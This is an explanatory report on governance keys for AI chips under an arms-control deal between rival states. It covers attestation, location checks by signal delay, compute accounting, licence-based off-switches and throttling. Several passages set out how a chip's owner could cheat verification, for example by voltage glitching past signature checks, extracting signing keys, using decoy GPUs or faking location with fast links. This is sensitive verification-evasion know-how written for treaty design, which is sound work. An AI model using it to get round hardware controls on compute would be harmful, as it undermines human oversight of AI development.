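# Reporting keys, disabling keys and fixed-rule hardware for AI chips under a deal between rival states

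## What is a governance key, and what can its holder do to an AI chip?

A governance key is a cryptographic key that lets its holder check, license, restrict or update an AI chip under an agreement. These chips, called accelerators, are specialised processors for training and running AI models, and include the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres. The largest models need great numbers of them, and few firms can make the chips. For these reasons, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control hardware more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy. Some engineers now propose building the rules, or the means of checking them, into the chip itself, but no states share governance keys today.

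Suppose that the United States and China agree to limit some form of AI training. Each runs large numbers of accelerators and wants evidence that the other is keeping to the limit, but neither will give up control of its own machines to get it. Within one country, a regulator could ask cloud companies how their customers use the chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) points out that rival states may have no intermediary they would both trust with such a close view of their AI programmes. Keys in the hardware would take the place of that intermediary, with each state holding some of the keys that cover the other's chips.

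The two states then have to settle how much power a key held by one may have over chips that the other owns and uses. Using the same mathematics, one key might let Beijing confirm which software an American chip is running, while another might let Beijing stop the chip.

### Keys and signatures

A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner can give to anyone. The owner uses the private key to compute a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. Before signing a message, a computer reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, which changes if even one character of the message does.

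This example shows how RSA, a common signature method, works, using unrealistically small numbers. A chip's public key is the pair 33 and 3, its private key is 7, and its report "firmware version 9" has a hash of 4. To sign the report, the chip raises 4 to the power 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. An inspector receives the report with the signature 16, computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. This matches the report's hash, so the signature is valid. If somebody had changed the report to "version 8", with a hash of 5, the inspector would still get 4 from the signature and would notice the mismatch.

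Anyone can factor a number as small as 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the private key. Real RSA keys are hundreds of digits long, and no known method lets an ordinary computer factor them in a useful time. Quantum computers might be able to, so Petrie and Aarne recommend newer signature methods that should withstand them.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed that exact message, but the message may still be false. A signature does nothing to a machine by itself, so the power a key gives its holder depends largely on who checks the signature. If an inspector checks a signature made by the chip, the result helps the inspector decide whether to believe a report. If the chip checks a signature made by an outsider, and its circuits or software make some action depend on the result, the outsider has some control over the chip.

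### Firmware and secure boot

The most important signature a chip checks is the one on its own firmware. Firmware is the low-level software that controls a device's basic functions, and on an AI chip it can affect what the chip reports, how fast it runs and whether it runs at all. Secure boot is a check at power-on that lets only signed firmware start. Many devices add rollback protection, which compares the firmware's version number with a stored value to prevent anyone from reinstalling an old version with known security flaws.

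Each layer of software authenticates the next, starting with the hardware root of trust, a small part of the chip that nobody can alter after manufacture. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes the sequence for Hopper and Blackwell, two recent generations of NVIDIA GPU. A security processor on the GPU starts from unchangeable memory as soon as the power comes on. The host computer then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, together with a hash, a public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which authenticates and launches the main management software. The chip presumably also holds a fixed record of the genuine public key, because otherwise an attacker could sign firmware with his own key and send the matching public key with it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell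 and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that, as a result, the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

An owner with a good laboratory may be able to get round the signature check. In the usual attack, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, the owner replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the signature, so that a bad signature passes. Some chips have defences against this, but Nertney and Mandakolathur put sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of NVIDIA's protections. That limit is sensible for a commercial product, but under a treaty the party with the strongest motive to cheat has physical access to the chips.

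### Four keys that are easy to confuse

Each chip contains its own signing key. NVIDIA fuses a key onto each GPU as the basis of its identity. The chip uses its signing key for attestation, which means signing statements about its identity, firmware, location or use that an outsider can check. In a sound design, no person ever holds the private half of the key. A rival state would hold only the public half, which would let it check reports but do nothing else. A thief who extracted the private half could sign false reports in that one chip's name, either to hide a violation or to fake one, but could not use the key to slow the chip down.

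A public key alone doesn't prove that it belongs to a real chip, so the manufacturer uses a certifying key to sign a certificate for it. NVIDIA documents a chain of certifying keys for one of its switch trays (networking equipment, not a GPU). A root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies other keys at the manufacturing facilities, and those certify the individual devices. The tray's own private key stays in a security chip on the tray.

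Someone who held only a certifying key could certify a chip that does not exist. An ordinary laptop with a certified key pair would then pass as an accelerator and send reports that show no violations. The holder could also revoke a certificate. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the fields in a GPU attestation result, includes fields for a certificate's status and the reason for any revocation. A chip with a revoked certificate keeps computing, but its reports fail verification, which hurts the owner only if something else depends on them.

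A rival might therefore ask to certify devices itself, to avoid relying on the other side's manufacturer. Some current hardware doesn't allow this. The external roots of trust that NVIDIA documents, which are separate security chips, accept only certificates that lead back to NVIDIA's own root. But NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network device has extra slots for customers' certificate chains, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, so adding a second certifier seems to require product design more than research.

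An outside authority holds the private half of the licence-issuing key and the chip holds the public half, the reverse of the arrangement for the device's signing key. The authority signs operating licences, which expire, and a chip without a current licence slows down or stops. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design that stores the public keys in mask ROM, memory whose contents are permanently fixed at the factory, which should prevent an owner from substituting a different key. The holder of the licence-issuing key can keep a chip running by signing licences or halt it by refusing to. The key does not give access to the chip's data, and it does not by itself let anyone rewrite the chip's software.

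The firmware signing key does allow that, which makes it the broadest of the four. At present the manufacturer normally holds the private half, and the chip's root of trust contains the means of checking its signatures. Within the limits of the physical circuits, the key's holder can approve code that adds a licence requirement to a chip that never had one, changes what the chip measures, or makes it sign untrue reports. But the holder cannot install the code alone. Petrie and Aarne note that where updates are voluntary, operators can leave them uninstalled. Their remedy is to require licences and have each licence specify a minimum firmware version, so that an owner who skips the update eventually loses use of the chip. A state that held both the licence-issuing key and the firmware signing key could therefore impose new rules on an unwilling owner, unless the chip also required signatures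 from other parties.

An American company owns both the certifying key and the firmware signing key for an NVIDIA GPU in a Chinese data centre, so negotiators would start from an imbalance.

### Three designs

A deal could give a rival very different combinations of these powers. Three designs cover most of the range.

| Design | What the rival's key can do | If the rival stops cooperating |
|---|---|---|
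| Attestation-only | Sign or check reports about the chip, without changing what it does | The chip runs as before |
| Enforcement-capable | Throttle, lock or disable the chip, through the key's use or its withholding | The chip may slow down or stop |
| Fixed-function | Nothing beyond a few rules set at manufacture, which no key holder can later widen | The chip runs as before, within those rules |

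Before the current proposals, Sastry and colleagues had already listed physical limits on the networking between chips, remote enforcement through hardware, and multiparty control over risky training runs as separate ideas. The first is close to a fixed-function design. The other two both give someone a key that can be used for enforcement.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possibilities a little differently. One of its categories, rules that the chip enforces automatically but that authorised parties can update, does not fit neatly into the table. A chip with an updatable cap on training looks just like a fixed-function chip when it leaves the factory. But whoever can sign a new ruleset (the set of computations that the chip will allow or refuse) may be able to tighten the cap until the chip is useless for serious work.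 Such a chip therefore belongs with the enforcement-capable designs, even if its current rules are mild.

### The flexHEG proposal

Much of the detailed engineering thinking on this subject concerns one proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which nobody currently sells. A flexHEG is a tamper-protected addition to an accelerator. It consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure, and it checks or enforces agreed rules.

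The guarantee processor is a separate, auditable processor that monitors the accelerator and applies the rules. Ideally it sits between the accelerator and the outside world, with access to the data and instructions that pass in either direction. Petrie and Aarne argue for keeping it separate because a small processor that does not have to be fast can have a published design, open to inspectors from both states, while the accelerator's design stays a trade secret. For developers outside the chip companies, they favour building it into the network interface controller, which links an accelerator to machines elsewhere in the data centre, because that traffic already has to pass through the controller.

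The secure enclosure physically protects the accelerator and the guarantee processor, and how strong it must be depends on what the chip has to do under the deal. For reporting, a tamper-evident enclosure is enough, since inspectors only need to find out about tampering afterwards. Guaranteeing future use takes a stronger enclosure, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break it open and keep using the chip without the rules. Petrie and Aarne therefore want an enclosure that detects the attack and permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can do this. In the overview by Petrie and colleagues, tampering always erases the private key with which the device signs its claims, and optionally also blows microscopic fuses on the AI chip. They keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can turn the enclosure into a kill switch by triggering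 it remotely.

An earlier version of the proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), called the guarantee processor a "secure processor" and focused mostly on rules that the chip would enforce by itself. By 2025 the same group had concluded that early flexHEGs probably could not achieve the original vision of chips that enforce a shared ruleset without reporting anything to anyone, and treated reporting alone as a major alternative. The group argues that flexHEGs set up only for verification would give states no new coercive power, which seems right as long as nobody can change the setup.

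The hardware is at an early stage and a long way from something that two hostile governments could rely on. The 2024 report mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, with no claim that it would meet the full security requirements, and Petrie and Aarne refer to a prototype that measures power use. Ansari puts on-chip metering, including the guarantee-processor version, in the category "requires R&D" and cites an earlier judgement that no functional prototypes exist, which is slightly harsh given these early devices. Ansari also relays an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years for development, and that it would take a further 4 years before enough of the chips were in use.

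Whoever builds the guarantee processor could gain the same power as a key holder by hiding a flaw in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider two blocs that distrust each other's engineering. They suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. They reject the same swap for the guarantee processor, because bloc A could plant a flaw in the licence mechanism and later use it to restrict bloc B's chips. They also raise the option of fitting each device with two processors, one from each bloc, and locking it whenever their outputs disagree. This should stop either bloc from secretly loosening the rules, but a bloc that had compromised its own processor could shut the chip down without a key by making the outputs differ.

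## How does a chip prove what it has been doing, and what does a rival learn?

An attestation-only deal could begin with existing hardware. Recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs sign reports about themselves on request, mainly so that cloud customers can check a machine before sending it confidential data. A treaty inspector could request the same reports, but they would contain only part of the information needed to verify a limit on AI training.

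### One attestation, step by step

An inspector in Beijing might want to check a Blackwell GPU in Ohio. *EnclaveX* (2026), a paper on confidential AI computing, describes the attestation exchange for the earlier Hopper generation. The process is identical for a single Blackwell chip, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

1. The inspector's computer (the verifier) sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
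2. The GPU gathers its measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and configuration.
3. The GPU puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it with its attestation key. Because the nonce is new, the owner cannot answer with a report that the chip signed last month.
4. The GPU also sends the public halves of its attestation key and its identity key. With further certificates from the GPU's driver software, these form a certificate chain. The verifier checks it and asks an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
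5. The report identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference measurements for those versions and compares them with the ones in the report. If they all match, the verifier assumes that the GPU is in the expected state.

The verifier can also leave the checking to NVIDIA. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, from Intel and NVIDIA, describe a remote attestation service that receives the report, looks up the reference values and certificates, and returns a signed result. NVIDIA's documentation lists an overall true-or-false value and the nonce among the result's fields. Intel also runs a verification service, but it forwards GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service and issues no combined result when that service is down.

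This arrangement would be awkward for a rival state, because even an inspector who does the comparison on his own computer needs NVIDIA's certificates, reference measurements and revocation service. An American company, or a government able to give it orders, could therefore make an unaltered chip fail the check or an altered one pass. Under a treaty, both sides would presumably need to examine the reference values in advance, and each would need its own copy of the checking service.

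Passing attestation shows that a genuine NVIDIA chip started up with firmware and a driver that NVIDIA recognises. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a fuller check, in which the server's main processor also signs a measurement of the virtual machine that will use the GPU. Both measurements describe the software at launch, and NVIDIA calls the attestation handshake "typically a one-time startup event". An owner could load a training program an hour later, and the next report might look the same.

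Proof of identity can still help inspectors detect fake hardware. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who are accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly used non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors. Those replicas would have failed a test that required them to sign a fresh nonce. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then confirming them with an attestation from a powered-on chip.

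### What a report could cover

A limit on training calls for much more than a firmware check. The table lists five kinds of claim in rough order of difficulty.

| Claim | What the inspector would learn | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware | The chip is genuine and started with recognised software | Deployed |
| Location | The chip is within a certain distance of a known server | Demonstrated; NVIDIA offers a version but has not explained its method |
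| Amount of computation | How many operations the chip has performed | Proposed; existing counters are not secure enough |
| Cluster size | How many chips worked together | Proposed |
| Type of workload | Whether the chips were training a model or doing something else | Demonstrated with cooperative users, untested against cheating |

### Location from signal delay

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond. Suppose a landmark, a server whose position the inspector knows, sends a challenge to a chip and receives the signed answer 5 milliseconds later. The signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is at most 2.5 × 200 = 500 km away. If the chip spent some of that time computing its signature, or the cable took a detour, the chip is closer. Each landmark's distance limit gives a circle around it, and the chip must be where all the circles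 overlap.

The owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A chip in Frankfurt could delay its replies to a Frankfurt landmark until it seemed to be in Singapore. A chip in Singapore, about 10,000 km away, could not seem to be in Frankfurt, because its signal needs at least 100 milliseconds for the round trip through fibre. Response time can therefore prove that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it is far from one. To show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, the inspector has to show that it is close to somewhere else. This suits a treaty in which each side declares its sites, because an honest owner then has good reason to answer quickly.

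Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the method on rented GPUs. For a Blackwell B200, 169 probes from a public measurement network timed their connections to the host computer. The nearest probe's connection took 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the host within 79 km of it. One probe's reading was physically impossible given its registered position. Without that probe, the others placed the host within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites.

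The result depends heavily on having a landmark nearby. In another of their tests, on a machine in Sofia, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the delays alone could not rule out Reykjavik as its location. The B200 test is also less useful for a treaty because the probes timed the host's network connection instead of a signed answer from the GPU itself.

Some methods get tighter estimates by using typical internet delays instead of the physical limit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one that builds a probability map for each landmark from historical data. These estimates are easier to fool. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an owner could make a chip appear to be somewhere else by using dark fibre (spare cable outside the ordinary internet) and other fast links to shorten the delay. This trick does not defeat the physical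 limit, but a cautious inspector might still calculate that limit from the speed of light in a vacuum, since radio links can be faster than glass fibre. That would increase the 500 km to 750 km.

The answer also has to come from the right chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, describe a cheat in which the owner moves the real GPU and leaves a decoy to reply in its place. The signature should prevent this, but they warn that attackers with physical access could extract the private signing key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, regard the private key as the main weak point.

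Tee and Happel instead propose to identify chips by small manufacturing differences. In their test, many parts of the GPU race to increase a shared counter, and these differences affect the order in which they reach it. The verifier picks a new starting number each time, which changes the race, so old answers can't be reused. They tried this on 24 H200 GPUs, with two starting numbers and ten runs for each. A single run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time.

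However, each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and each millisecond corresponds to 100 km. An owner who found a way to finish the test 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. Tee and Happel acknowledge that such a speed-up could defeat the method. They also have not yet established that the fingerprints stay the same after a chip has travelled or changed temperature.

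Cost is unlikely to prevent location checks. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, and mention a rudimentary prototype for the H100. But whoever controls a landmark can falsify its timings, so each state would want its own landmarks. These would have to be in or near the other state's territory to be useful.

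### Fleet Intelligence

Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service for data-centre GPUs, is the closest thing to a working system of remote reports. The owner installs a small program on each server. NVIDIA has published the program's source code so that anyone can see what it collects. The program sends data on power, temperature, utilisation and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service, and does not change the server's configuration. It also sends signed measurements from the GPU to the remote attestation service, daily or on demand, and a dashboard shows the owner a pass or a fail.

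On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It describes the service as a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that administers export controls. NVIDIA says the service covers over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a modest share of the chips in use, given that NVIDIA's own cloud alone has hundreds of thousands. NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites in person, which suggests that it does not consider the remote reports sufficient.

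The statement does not explain how the location check works. According to TRT World, an NVIDIA official told reporters before the release, amid suspicion in Beijing, that the feature estimated location from delays in communication with NVIDIA-run servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a timetable for the new requirement or a precise method for the audits.

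The service monitors Hopper GPUs but offers attestation only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. NVIDIA describes no function that adds up training computation or identifies the model in use. The utilisation figures come from ordinary monitoring software on a server that the owner controls, so a dishonest owner could presumably alter them before reporting them. That may not matter much to a company checking its own machines for faults, but a treaty inspector would be checking the owner.

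### Computation, clusters and workloads

A treaty that limits training would need a way to count the arithmetic that chips perform. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips. He considers them the weakest basis for metering an adversary, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. Signing the total would not help if the chip's owner could change the counter first.

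Even with perfect counters, an inspector would need to know which chips worked together to tell one large job from many small ones. If a deal capped each model at 10²⁵ operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, ten thousand chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second would reach the cap in about 29 days. Each chip's counter would then read only 10²¹, and ten thousand small, unrelated jobs would produce the same readings.

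Some of the hardware for such a claim already exists. Several recent NVIDIA switches and network adapters support attestation, but only of their own identity and firmware, not of how many GPUs they connect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes network taps, vetted by both sides, that would intercept the data passing between chips so that a trusted system could compare it with the declared work. The paper lists both the taps and the analysis among the problems that still need research.

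Scher and Thiergart would avoid the count by limiting the chips' connections. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check much of this by looking at the equipment, without seeing any code. They also warn that better methods of distributed training may let groups of perhaps 5,000 chips do a large training run together, so an inspector could not assume that a modest cluster is harmless.

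Ansari cites classifiers that distinguished AI training from other workloads with 95% accuracy, across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. The tests used cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tried the classifiers on disguised workloads. Even without disguise, most of the jobs that such a classifier flags could be harmless. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs a month, of which 100 are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would flag 95 of the training runs along with 495 harmless jobs.

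Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious version, in which the chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis. The inspector would have to work out from the logs which code ran and where the model and data were, even if the owner had written the program to hide this. They list this as an unsolved problem and expect states could get around all the chip-based and device-based methods until research makes substantial progress.

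Compute accounting can work with imperfect evidence. As Scher and Thiergart describe it, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, and the verifier re-runs a sample of them in a facility that both sides trust. The owner then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the checks account for 95% of them, 360,000 remain, which at the speed given earlier is about 5 × 10²³ operations, or a twentieth of the cap. If the same share went unexplained every month, an owner could fit an entire forbidden run into those hours in 20 months.

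### Chips that do not answer

A report covers one chip at one moment and cannot force the owner to allow the next one. Alpay and Alpay concede that a host with physical control of a machine can cut the power, refuse to run the test or avoid the landmarks. With an attestation-only key, the rival would notice that reports had stopped and could complain, but could not tell from that alone whether the chip had broken, gone missing or started forbidden work.

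Undeclared chips are harder still to check. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking that declared computing follows the rules from checking that no large undeclared computing exists. Signed reports help mostly with the first task, and can help with the second only if the inspector already has a list of the chips that should be reporting. Scher and Thiergart suggest building that list by monitoring chip factories, or by having each state declare its chips and then holding inspections. A factory outside the scheme could supply chips that never appear on the list.

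Avellar and Grunewald note that delay checks would also miss a listed chip diverted during shipping or storage, because a chip can respond to landmarks only once it is installed and connected to a network.

### What the reports give away

Even a state that keeps to the deal has reasons to worry about reports. A list of device identities reveals how many advanced chips a country has. Firmware versions could show an attacker which known security flaws to exploit, and exact locations could help a saboteur pick a building. If the rival also received the kind of data that Fleet Intelligence collects, a sudden rise in power use across a site might reveal that a major training run had started. Baker and colleagues worry most about models, data and code, and warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information.

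Some of this disclosure is avoidable. Scher and Thiergart note that a location check might reveal only a chip's general area. A single 5-millisecond reply places the chip within a circle of about 785,000 km², larger than Texas. But a rival who could time replies from many places would soon narrow the area down, as Alpay and Alpay did with the B200. To prevent this, the agreement could limit which landmarks may send challenges. The owner could also add a fixed delay to every reply, which widens the circle without letting a distant chip seem near.

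Hashes could protect the records of what the chips did. Each month the owner could give the rival a hash of every entry in the job register, and later reveal only the entries that an inspector picked at random. If the owner had changed any of those entries in the meantime, they would no longer match their hashes. The owner should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, a rival who knew that an entry contained one of 50 site names could hash all 50 and see which one matched.

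Zero-knowledge proofs let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. An owner might prove that the signed counters at a site add up to less than the cap while keeping the total secret, though the proof would be no more reliable than the counters. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a flexHEG could check workloads by comparing the contents of a chip's memory with the declared job, without leaking sensitive information. They also consider whether Confidential Computing, the NVIDIA security mode that includes attestation, might let code approved by both sides examine a model without revealing either side's secrets to the other. But they doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

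Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if the rival chooses the questions. If the rival can pick any number and ask whether a site has performed more operations than that, it could halve the remaining range each time and narrow the secret total to about a millionth of the starting range with 20 questions. The agreement would therefore have to fix the thresholds in advance and limit how often either side may ask.

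## How can a key throttle, lock or disable a chip?

An inspector who holds only an attestation key may learn that a chip has broken a rule but can't use the key to stop the chip. Engineers can design a chip so that a key holder can stop it in one of two ways. The chip can run until it receives a signed command to stop, or it can run only while it has a signed permission, which expires unless the key holder renews it.

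A stop command works well when the person who gives it controls something the machine needs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single AI agent, or a whole company account, by blocking the agent's credentials. A rival state does not have that kind of control over a chip in somebody else's building. Its command would have to pass through the owner's network, and the owner could filter it out or unplug the cable. Petrie and colleagues conclude that an expiring licence is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device.

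If a chip needs a licence that expires, its owner can't keep it running by disconnecting it from the network, because it stops when the licence isn't renewed. The method also works for chips that were never online. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that a chip can check a licence entirely offline and that owners can renew by physical delivery. A data centre with no outside connection could send its renewal request out on a memory stick and receive the new licence the same way.

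### Petrie's two designs

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sketched an early version of the idea (CNAS, 2024), in which a security module blocks a chip unless the chip has valid, up-to-date firmware and, where applicable, a current operating licence. James Petrie, lead author of the 2025 flexHEG overview, has since worked out two designs in more detail.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware update, requiring no new hardware, that makes a chip look for a licence whenever it starts. The licence is a small signed file containing the chip's device number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip rejects any licence made out to another device or numbered no higher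 than the last one it used, so an owner can't use one licence on several chips or use it twice.

The chip must store the last number in memory that its owner cannot rewrite. Petrie suggests using spare electronic fuses, each of which can be blown only once, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them. If each licence used one fuse, a chip with 100 to spare and a five-year life could accept a licence about every 18 days. Petrie inferred from public documents that NVIDIA's H100 has the most important security features for the scheme, and he roughly estimated that a robust version would take six months to develop. However, an owner who got past the firmware check once could use the chip without limit.

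The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore builds the check into the chip's circuits and repeats it thousands of times. Each copy, called a security block, also does a small job the chip needs to work, such as sending data left or right according to the first digit of the data's address. The sequence is as follows.

1. When the power comes on, the block's allowance is zero. The block generates a 128-bit random number, and the chip passes it to the owner.
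2. The owner sends the number to the authoriser, who holds the licence-issuing key. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The block checks the signature against its built-in public key and checks that the licence matches its random number. An old licence fails because the number has changed.
4. If the licence is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance. It then does its job, subtracting one for each operation.
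5. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job and the chip's computations fail. Other versions of licensing slow the chip instead.

The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block. Petrie cites a published circuit that uses fewer than 9,000 logic gates for elliptic-curve signatures, which serve the same purpose as the RSA signatures explained earlier. At four transistors per gate, he estimates about 40,000 transistors per block. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The public keys go in mask ROM, a permanent read-only memory. The block contains no secret key, so an owner who examined every transistor would find nothing that helps to forge a licence.

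Running the system could be harder than fitting it onto the chip. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips, a thousand blocks on each and two licences per block per day. The authoriser would then have to produce two billion signatures a day, or about 23,000 a second. It might combine many random numbers under one signature, but it would still have to use the private key constantly, which makes the key harder to lock away. Petrie also expects some owners to object to sending about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of an isolated data centre. The objection is reasonable, since encrypted secrets look just like random numbers.

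Nobody seems to have publicly built a security block, in silicon or on programmable test hardware. Ansari lists embedded off-switches among the mechanisms that still require research, and Axios still described the CNAS licence as a proposal in September 2026. The closest working systems do much less. Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* cites as a precedent, sells customers licences to unlock some functions of a processor, but few of those customers would attack the chip in a laboratory. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, has released a proof of concept that lets the owner of an AI model lease it to someone else and keep an off-switch. It runs on Intel CPUs, and the institute cautions that it may not be deployable as it stands, because of its performance and some hardware attacks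 that still need fixes.

### Restrictions short of a full stop

Either of Petrie's designs lets the authoriser single out one user. In the firmware version, each licence identifies the chip it is for. In the embedded version, the random number does not identify the chip, but the authoriser normally knows who is asking and can refuse that owner. Other designs give the key holder more or less choice about whom to restrict and how severely.

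Ansari reports a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU gradually slows to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. In the earlier example, ten thousand chips took 29 days to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. At 1% of that speed, the run would take about eight years.

Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, looked for finer control by restricting parts of a GPU's memory system. They simulated an NVIDIA A100 performing the calculations used to run language models. When they cut one setting for how the L2 cache, a store of fast memory on the chip, is organised to an eighth of its normal value, the GPU processed prompts 80% more slowly but generated answers at almost the same speed. Making the cache eight times slower to respond mainly slowed answer generation instead. The simulated chip settled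 at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

A treaty would probably focus more on training, which, like prompt processing, relies heavily on large matrix multiplications. If the 80% cut carried over, the 29-day run would take 145 days. The key holder could slow one user if each order named a device. But the owner could block a slow-down order sent from outside, just as it could block a stop command, so a treaty would do better to have chips slow down when their licence expires. Partial slowing also makes it easier to apply pressure, because a government that would hesitate to shut down a rival's data centre might be willing to cut its speed by 20%.

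A **region-locked** chip contacts landmark servers, as in the location checks described earlier, and restricts itself if it cannot show that it is in a permitted area. Unlike a licence, which can be delivered by courier, a region lock needs a live connection because the check measures how long the chip's replies take to arrive.

Petrie and colleagues class region locks as discretionary because whoever runs the landmarks decides which places count as permitted. The operator could also shut down one chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make this harder, but the operator could then ignore every chip that did not identify itself. Even with full anonymity, the operator could switch off a landmark. This would affect every chip that had no other landmark close enough, and those chips might all belong to one company. Chips that accept answers from several states' landmarks would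 be less exposed.

**Approval of individual workloads.** A chip could also require a signature before starting a particular training run. Petrie suggests, as future work, licences that cover only specific model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or approved workloads. The key holder could then let a company keep its chatbot running while refusing its next training run. This is the most selective of these powers, but it also requires the most disclosure, since a cautious key holder would want to know what it was approving. The chip would also have to recognise the approved job, and current methods are far from doing that against an owner who cheats, as the previous section described.

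**Fuses that blow after tampering** protect the other mechanisms from an owner with a good laboratory. In the flexHEG design, nobody can trigger them remotely, so a key holder cannot use them to single out a user. For early systems, Petrie and colleagues suggest simple sensors that detect a break-in and make the chip erase the memory it needs to start up. The danger is a false alarm, because blown fuses permanently disable a chip, while a chip with an expired licence works again once it gets a new one. A saboteur inside the building could blow the fuses deliberately, but someone with that access could also destroy the chips by force.

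### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a state owns 100,000 chips with 90-day licences, and the expiry dates are spread evenly over the 90 days. If the key holder stops renewing the licences, about 1,111 chips shut off each day. The table compares this with a fleet on 7-day licences.

| Days since renewals stopped | Chips off, 90-day licences | Chips off, 7-day licences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 14% |
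| 3 | 3% | 43% |
| 7 | 8% | 100% |
| 30 | 33% | 100% |
| 90 | 100% | 100% |

A 90-day licence may be too long to stop a violation. If the key holder stopped renewing licences for the ten thousand chips in the training example on the day a forbidden run began, the existing licences would last another 45 days on average. That would give the owner 450,000 chip-days, and the run needs only about 290,000. If the owner's software could keep training as chips shut down, the run would finish on about day 36. With 7-day licences, the owner would have only 35,000 chip-days, enough for 12% of the run.

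An accidental interruption to renewals does much more damage when licences are short. Suppose a software fault stops all renewals for three days, and every chip gets a new licence as soon as the service returns. With 90-day licences, about 3,300 of the 100,000 chips are off by the end of the three days, and the fleet loses 5,000 chip-days, or less than 2% of its capacity over that period. With 7-day licences, almost 43,000 chips are off by then, and the loss is about 64,000 chip-days, or 21%.

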